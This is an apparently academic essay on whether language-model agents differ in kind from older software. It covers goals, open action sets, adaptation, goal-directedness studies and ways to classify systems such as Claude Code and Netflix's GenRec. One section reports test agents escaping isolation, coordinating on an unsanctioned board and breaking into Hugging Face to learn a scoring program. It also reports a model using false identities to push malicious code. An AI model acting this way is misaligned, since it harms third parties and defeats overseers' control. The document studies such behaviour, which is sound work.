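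Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it works within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This describes a thermostat better than a language-model agent, whose user may give it a new objective every few minutes. They could answer that an objective set by a user is no more the system's own than one set by a programmer. That may be right, but their objection would then be to the goal's origin rather than its rigidity.

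Enactivists see a difference in kind between living things and machines. They count both a thermostat and a language-model agent as machines, so their view does not support such a difference between new software and old.

### Goals in ordinary language

If there is a break between old and new software, the most visible candidate is that people can now give a running system a goal in ordinary language. People could already change a running system's goal, for example by turning the dial on a thermostat. Remote Agent accepted much richer goals, but only in terms its engineers had defined.

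AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, is a harder case. DeepMind, which described it in January 2023, trained it by reinforcement learning on a vast range of tasks in simulated three-dimensional rooms. Each task had its own goal, such as holding one object or bringing two others together, and the program received it in a formal code.

Programs that use ordinary language aren't new either. Meta's Cicero negotiated with human players in English in 2022, although its goal was always to do well at Diplomacy. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU carried out typed English instructions to move simulated blocks. It could follow them because its world contained only a few blocks and Winograd had programmed what each word meant there.

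A language-model agent accepts a far wider range of goals than older systems do, and those goals can be less precise. The same agent can look for a cheap hotel near the station, repair a program or summarise a contract. A pricing program has to discover how to earn a profit, but it has an exact measure of profit. An agent asked for a cheap hotel near the station has to work out what counts as "cheap" and "near" as well as how to search.

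Chan and colleagues define underspecification only in terms of the method, so their definition doesn't cover vague goals, which older systems hardly ever had to interpret. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do cover them, and put the ability to interpret underspecified objectives at the top of their goal-complexity scale, one level above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That seems too high, since even a plain chatbot routinely interprets vague requests.

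### An open set of actions

The pricing programs chose among 15 prices. YouTube's recommender chose among millions of videos, but it could only recommend them. A language-model agent that can write and run programs is not limited to a fixed list of actions.

The difference is whether people had to describe each action and its effects, not how many possibilities there are. Remote Agent could combine its activities into more plans than anyone could write down, and a chess program can play more games than that. But Remote Agent's engineers had to specify what each activity required and what it would do. Nobody does this for every command that a language-model agent might write, because the model has learned from its training text what such commands usually do.

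Cicero falls in between. It could move its pieces only as the rules of Diplomacy allowed, but it could write almost anything to the other players, and a good message could change what they did on the board.

How open an agent's set of actions is depends as much on its tools as on its model. A customer-service agent that can only look up an order, issue a refund or call a colleague has three actions, however large its model is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise write that one model's profile may vary enormously with its environment and tools. Since only some language-model agents have an open set of actions, this feature is not a good way to separate all of them from older systems.

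### Means that nobody wrote

An incident in July 2026 shows how much an open set of actions can matter. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both describe the attack. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

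METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

The Morris worm also entered other people's computers without an operator, but Morris had written all four of its methods of entry. Anyone who read the worm's code could list everything it would try. No one could have made such a list for OpenAI's agents, because they worked out their methods as they went along. The agents also passed on what they had found, while copies of the worm only checked whether another copy was present.

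The pricing programs also learned a method that nobody had programmed, which was to punish price cuts. They could choose from only 15 prices, however, so the worst they could do was make a product expensive. OpenAI's agents had the same freedom to find their own methods, but their actions could reach another company's computers. The incident is therefore good evidence of a very large difference in underspecification, but underspecification was already part of the scale. The agents were also in a cyber evaluation, where looking for a way into a computer is part of the task.

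Fourie is interested in *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues because they help it achieve the goal it received. He mentions security incidents OpenAI has reported but does not count them as direct evidence of such goals. That seems too cautious if METR's reading of the Hugging Face attack is correct, because knowing how a scoring program works is useful mainly for getting a better score.

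Fourie puts more weight on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. He reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several false identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code, though he calls the case anecdotal. An email virus can also carry a persuasive message, but its author has to write the message beforehand and can't adjust it when someone replies.

### Actions that start to have different effects

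The third proposed difference in kind is that a language-model agent can adjust without retraining when the consequences of its actions change. This is the strongest of the three because it bears directly on the adaptation test.

The invoice robot would keep clicking "Save" even if an update made that button delete bills. If a language-model agent did the same job and a clerk added a sentence to its instructions saying that a new "Submit" button now stores bills, the agent would probably start clicking "Submit", although its network had not changed. A frozen policy with no way to receive that information would keep clicking "Save", as the robot does. A language-model agent may therefore pass the adaptation test where a frozen policy fails, when someone tells it about the change. This is an inference from how such agents work, and an experiment could prove it wrong. Telling the agent is fair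 because the test allows the subject to learn of the change.

Language-model agents were not the first to adjust without retraining, even if they do it over a much wider range. The precedent is again AdA, whose network was frozen after training but which remembered its earlier attempts at a task. If it did not know, for instance, what two objects would turn into when they touched, it tried things out, and it often did much better within a few attempts.

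However, language-model agents have an advantage because they can be told about a change. AdA had to discover a change by acting, and an agent that learns this way would find out that a button deletes bills only after deleting some. The changes also had to resemble those in AdA's training, and it could not have understood an accounting program.

Both systems can lose what they learn. A language-model agent that discovers the problem with "Save" by itself may repeat the mistake in its next run, unless it or a person has kept a note. A pricing program that is still learning keeps each lesson in its table until later experience overwrites it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider limited memory a severe obstacle to long-term goals in many language models.

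| System | Goal given while running | Actions | Adjusts to changed effects without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A number on a dial | On or off | No |
| Remote Agent | Formal goals in its engineers' terms | Activities in its model | Yes, for faults in its model |
| Cicero | None, since the aim is always to do well at Diplomacy | Legal moves and free messages | It responds to other players, but under fixed rules |
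| AdA | A coded goal for each task | Moving about and handling objects | Yes, after some attempts, in tasks like those it trained on |
| Language-model agent that can run code | Almost any request in ordinary language | Whatever its tools and permissions allow | Probably, if someone tells it or it notices |

Each entry in the table's last row has a precedent in an earlier row, but no earlier system comes close to matching the whole row. The combination matters most, as with the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues. A program that understood a vague request for a hotel could do little with it if all it could do was switch on a boiler, and access to the whole web would be of little use if the program accepted the request only in code.

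### How fully models use their abilities

If language-model agents were a new kind of agent, one might expect them to pursue goals more single-mindedly than older programs. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and abilities for a given goal, so a weak system can be fully goal-directed if it makes full use of what it has.

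Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the system's own abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the system used everything it had, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. With four blocks, neighbouring heights differ by 1 cm on average. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, so it is nearly useless for distinguishing blocks of similar height. Averaging nine measurements reduces the typical error to 0.3 cm.

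To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it just to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks it had estimated as tallest. Suppose that this builder's towers average 16.8 cm, while two random blocks average 15 cm. If the model's own towers average 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. (These results are invented.)

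One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities.

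One of the models responded to encouragement and discouragement, which a thermostat presumably would not. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse.

The models may have had good reason to stop early, since developers often train them to be brief and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring the same block nine times. Everitt and colleagues recognise this and claim to measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. Newer agents are much better at long tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about them.

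Under this definition, a thermostat would score close to 1, higher than most of the language models, because it has no spare ability to hold back. Language-model agents have vastly more ability than a thermostat but, by this measure, use a smaller share of it. This may be a reason to doubt the measure, but it also fits the unease many people feel about calling a thermostat less goal-directed than a chatbot.

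### A model, a maze and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. The model was given the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. They compared its moves with those of A*, a search method from the 1960s that always finds a shortest route on these grids.

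The model chose one of the best available moves 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Walls had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the route and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

In one version of the most revealing experiment, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. In another version there was no door, but the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key.

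This resembles the adaptation test, because taking the key opens the way in one version and does nothing in the other. The frozen model's behaviour changed from 100% to 17%, but a script with the rule "if there is a door, fetch the key" would have changed completely, and nobody would say that it had adapted. To distinguish adaptation from following a fixed rule, the researchers would have to show the model the same grid twice and tell it the second time that the door was unlocked, or that the "up" command now moved it down.

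Arghal and colleagues suggest that the 17% arose because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. Older systems rarely fail in this way. An invoice robot can contain the wrong rule, but it has no associations learned from training text that could compete with its instructions.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. This is limited evidence, because with only four directions to choose from, a random move would often be right on the reconstructed grid too.

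Another small network predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. It predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% by chance. There is therefore a faint trace of a plan. The researchers have not shown that the model uses this information. Its moves changed only when they altered its internal activity in every layer at once, at certain points in the text.

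A* would have made every move correctly in all of these grids, so the language model was not better at reaching the goal. Its advantage was that it needed only a text description of the task and could have done a different task afterwards. In both studies, the difference between old and new systems is breadth, as it is in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings.

Neither result would persuade Rajcic and Søgaard, who hold that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could avoid some of the absurd results of earlier measures, because it separates the ability to reach a goal from the willingness to pursue it. But they still worry about agents that influence one another. If two mice want the same piece of cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations quickly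 become unmanageable as the possible decisions multiply. Everitt's experiments with blocks and Arghal's with grids each involved only one model, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents in contact with one another.

### Can a difference in degree make a new category?

A large enough difference in degree can justify a separate category even if no new property appears. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from a scale for self-driving cars. At level 2 of that scale, the driver has to stay engaged, while at level 3 the car can do all the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. The driver's job changes between these levels even though the technology improves gradually.

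The law does something similar with people. Fourie notes that children can hold rights and duties but generally can't make contracts as adults do. Judgement matures gradually, but the law has to set an age, which divides people into two groups with different powers.

Fourie thinks that measuring how much agency a system has does not settle what type of agency it has. He distinguishes moral from legal agency, individual from collective, and human from non-human. A corporation is a conventional case of collective, legal, non-human agency. An AI system with legal agency would be a case of individual, legal, non-human agency, which he classes as controversial. He thinks it unlikely that any AI meets the much higher standard for moral agency. In this sense, a difference in kind is partly something people decide to create, and a system's abilities can only give them reasons for or against doing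 so.

One good reason to divide a scale at a particular point is a gap in the cases there. Software has no such gap between scripted systems and the most capable agents, because Cicero, AdA and office workflows with one language-model step all fall between them.

The other, much stronger reason for a new category is that people have to handle language-model agents differently from older systems. A careful reader of the Morris worm's code could have found every method of attack before the worm ran. Nobody could have read a pricing program's strategy in advance, but anyone could have listed the 15 prices it could choose from. Neither kind of inspection works for an agent that interprets a vague goal and can write its own programs.

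Language models can fall on either side of that line, and so can other systems. A language model that only picks one of three branches in an invoice workflow falls on the older side, along with the pricing program. A successor to AdA that could take any goal and use any tool would fall on the newer side, even if it had not been trained on text.

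## Classifying newer systems

Anyone who buys, builds or regulates a language-model agent has to classify it, whether or not it is a new kind of agent. The older cases suggest five steps for doing so.

1. State what counts as part of the system, including any training that continues after release, because YouTube's recommender passes the adaptation test only if its retraining counts.
2. Record each property separately, because feedback and persistence alone would put MCAS in the same class as Remote Agent, which could plan.
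3. Note what the system may do without approval, because Google's cooling software took control of real equipment without needing a new way to choose settings.
4. Judge the product that people use, not its name or the model inside it, because an invoice script stays the same when its seller starts calling it agentic.
5. Classify the system again when any of this changes, because Knight Capital's new code switched on a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

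The properties to record are the ones in the comparative table: feedback and persistence, the four characteristics, and the result of the adaptation test.

The fourth step can be difficult when one product contains several models. Weber recommends classifying such a product at the level its user sees, and recording what lies beneath that level as a property of the parts. This works for an office assistant but not for MCAS, because the pilots' manuals left it out. Software that nobody sees is better classified at the point where it acts.

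### A workflow that sorts tickets

UiPath sells ready-made language-model steps for ordinary automation workflows. One of them, Categorize, takes a text and a list of categories with descriptions, and returns a category. UiPath's *Frequently asked questions* suggests using it to sort and route service desk requests. Suppose a company does this with three categories: hardware, software and passwords.

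The system is the workflow, including its model step. The developer and the company that trained the model are outside it, and the workflow has no training of its own.

Underspecification is low overall, but higher than in the invoice robot, because nobody has written a rule for telling a broken screen from a frozen program. The developer has little control over how the model tells them apart. UiPath restricts free-form instructions in such steps so that it can be more confident the model will follow them.

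Directness depends on whether a person checks the result. UiPath recommends human checks on the output of these steps, though not in every workflow, and a developer can write a fixed rule for when to request one. Without a check, the workflow acts directly, but it can only put a ticket in one of three queues. The choice of category would matter much more if the passwords queue fed a program that reset accounts automatically.

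The workflow fails the adaptation test. If the company disbanded its hardware team and nobody read the hardware queue any more, the model would keep sending tickets there until a developer changed the workflow, because it receives only the ticket and the category descriptions.

The model can change without the developer doing anything. In early 2026, UiPath announced automatic moves from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. Customers can't choose the model behind Categorize, so such a replacement could suddenly change how it sorts tickets. That is a good reason to test the workflow again, but the workflow's profile would probably stay the same, since a much better model would still be picking one of three categories.

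### Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as a layer that surrounds a model, provides it with tools and manages what it reads. If a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, the model might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

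The system here includes the model, the tools, any saved notes and the software that reviews the model's commands. It excludes Anthropic's training of the model, because that takes place before release. But a user can switch to another model during a session, which is a reason to reconsider the ratings.

Claude Code probably passes the adaptation test within a session. If an update made a command delete files that it used to copy, the model could learn of the change from the output or from the user. A new session starts without the old conversation and loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's saved notes. The model might have to relearn any lesson missing from that portion. An experimenter could test all this by changing what a command does halfway through a task.

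Claude Code's directness of impact depends on its settings, which vary by user. In Plan mode, the model explores and proposes changes without editing the source files. In Manual mode, it asks before editing a file or running a command. In Auto mode, a second program reviews most actions and blocks those it considers risky. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* accordingly rates the product from 1 to 4 on a five-level scale of autonomy. According to AgentLab's *Anthropic Research*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

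Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes auto mode's initial release as an optional preview. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Claude Code as most people first encounter it therefore became more direct that day, with the same models and tools. Google's cooling software had changed in a similar way in 2018.

How much difference this made depends on how carefully people had been reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The researchers replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command.

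| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human tester | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that people stopped only six of the commands that Auto mode let through, so adding a human check to the automatic one would have helped very little. The testers may have had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also defending a change it had decided to make. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people for constant approval doesn't work, but points out that Auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

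An assessor should therefore record how often people refuse a request, as well as whether the system makes one. The assessor should also record directness and danger separately. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, Auto mode makes Claude Code's impact more direct because it removes a person from the process, even if it also stops more harmful commands. It also matters whether anyone can undo an action. Claude Code can restore a file it has edited, but not a database it has changed on another computer.

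### A language model that ranks films

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that Netflix tested on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks. Ordinary software writes out a member's viewing history in words, and a language model reads this once and scores every title in the catalogue. The model writes no text when it makes recommendations, has no tools, and can't recommend anything outside the catalogue.

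The model first learns about Netflix's films and members, then learns to rank titles. Netflix repeats the second stage of training more often, to keep up with new releases and members' changing interests. For this classification, the system includes the repeated training but not the engineers who choose its objective.

Long-term planning is the hardest property to rate. Netflix wants members to stay as well as press play, so other models estimate how strongly each kind of viewing correlates with results such as members coming back. These estimates become weights in the training. Suppose that, among members with similar histories, 50 next played a football film and 30 a chess film. A model trained on these numbers alone would rank football first. If each chess play has a weight of 2 and each football play a weight of 1, chess counts as 60 and ranks first.

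The YouTube program that Chen and colleagues described in 2018 also gave some choices more weight in training than others, but it based those weights on the rewards that followed over the next few hours. Netflix's weights are estimates based on correlation. If people who like chess films would have stayed anyway, the ranker will favour chess films without keeping any more people. Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning gave further gains in early trials but cost too much to train. So although GenRec contains a language model, it plans no more than the older program did, and arguably less.

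GenRec passes the adaptation test for what members play next, as long as the training continues. If members with a certain history stopped playing chess films, training on the new records would lower those films' scores. It is less clear whether GenRec passes for long-term effects. Someone would also have to update the models that set the weights, and even then a correlation could remain after the effect had gone.

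In the test, GenRec raised Netflix's main measure by 0.006%, a tiny gain that was statistically significant only because so many people use the service.

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which it matters more where the system's boundary is drawn. PLUM is a language model, based on Google's Gemini, that proposes videos for YouTube and trains on about 250 million new examples a day. Other software ranks its proposals before anyone sees them, so PLUM alone has little directness of impact, while the whole recommender has a great deal.

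| | Ticket workflow | Claude Code in Auto mode | GenRec, with repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and persistence | Borderline | Yes, during a session | Yes |
| Underspecification | Low, except in one step | High | High |
| Directness of impact | High unless a person checks | High | High |
| Goal-directedness | Low | Fairly high | High |
| Long-term planning | Low | High | Medium |
| Adaptation test | Fails | Probably passes | Passes for the next play |
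| May do without approval | Put a ticket in one of three queues | Edit files and run most commands | Choose the order of titles |
| Classify again if | A category starts an action | The mode, model or tools change | Training stops or the weights change |

All three systems contain a language model, but only Claude Code looks much different from the older systems. The ticket workflow's profile is close to the invoice robot's, and GenRec's is close to the older YouTube recommender's.

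### Current definitions and older systems

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 products that met four criteria for agency. A product must do most of a task independently. It must work from a high-level request and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself. It must be able to write to a computer and choose its own tools. It must also cope with vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

All eight systems in the comparative table fail the last criterion. Remote Agent comes closest, because it worked from high-level goals, linked many activities and operated real equipment, but it could do nothing outside its engineers' model. The Morris worm acted independently on thousands of computers but could not take on any other task.

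This result is probably acceptable for the purpose of *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which was to document influential current products. It doesn't imply that Remote Agent wasn't an agent. The index declines to choose among existing definitions of an agent, and it lists cybernetics and reinforcement learning among the fields that have long had their own.

Weber defines an agent as a component that takes a prompt and returns a response. This definition also excludes all eight, but it includes the model step in the ticket workflow, which has one of the weakest profiles above. Weber would accept both results, having written that "LLM agent" would be more precise and that "AI agent" is simply the established term.

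Some definitions exclude older systems mainly by requiring a language model. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Without "LLM", this would also describe a thermostat, which operates a switch in a loop to keep a room at 20°C.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as quoted by AgentLab, defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". This definition isn't limited to language models, so it clearly covers Remote Agent and Google's 2018 cooling software. It also covers the pricing program if changing a price counts as using a tool, and the recommender if displaying a video does.

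Whether the thermostat, the RPA robot, MCAS, the selling algorithm and the worm are agents depends on what counts as AI. If a program with fixed rules can be an AI system, the worm and the thermostat are both agents. Anthropic could easily count Remote Agent as an agent, since it was clearly AI research. Anthropic would probably want to exclude the thermostat, but would need to define "AI" to do so.

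### One label or a profile

A yes-or-no label is much easier to use. A company can tell whether a rule applies to it without debating how much planning its software does, and an inspector can check whether the company has complied. Even researchers who treat agency as a matter of degree sometimes need a cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, for example, used one to choose 30 products from 95 candidates.

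Profiles take more work and more information. The same project looked for 45 facts about each product and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Its annotators had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 entries, which suggests that people can apply a detailed scheme consistently. That low count probably overstates how well they would agree independently, because the second annotator reviewed the first one's work.

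The label "agent" also hides important changes. On 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions stopped requesting most approvals, but Claude Code was an agent by any of these definitions both before and after the change. The label can also miss dangerous systems. A definition that requires planning or generality excludes MCAS, while one that requires only feedback and persistence includes every thermostat.

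Cut-offs also give companies a reason to design around them. If a law applied only to software that made three tool calls by itself, a company could have its product ask the user to click "continue" after every second call. Judging by Anthropic's figures, users would nearly always do so.

These problems are smaller when a label serves one purpose and depends on the property that matters for that purpose. A rule about emergency stops could apply to any program that acts without approval, and a rule about repeated testing to any program that keeps learning after release. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading works this way because it depends on human intervention, not on planning, learning or language models. It therefore covers a program like the selling algorithm of 2010. Three of the four definitions above exclude such a program, and the fourth includes it only if a fixed rule counts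 as AI.
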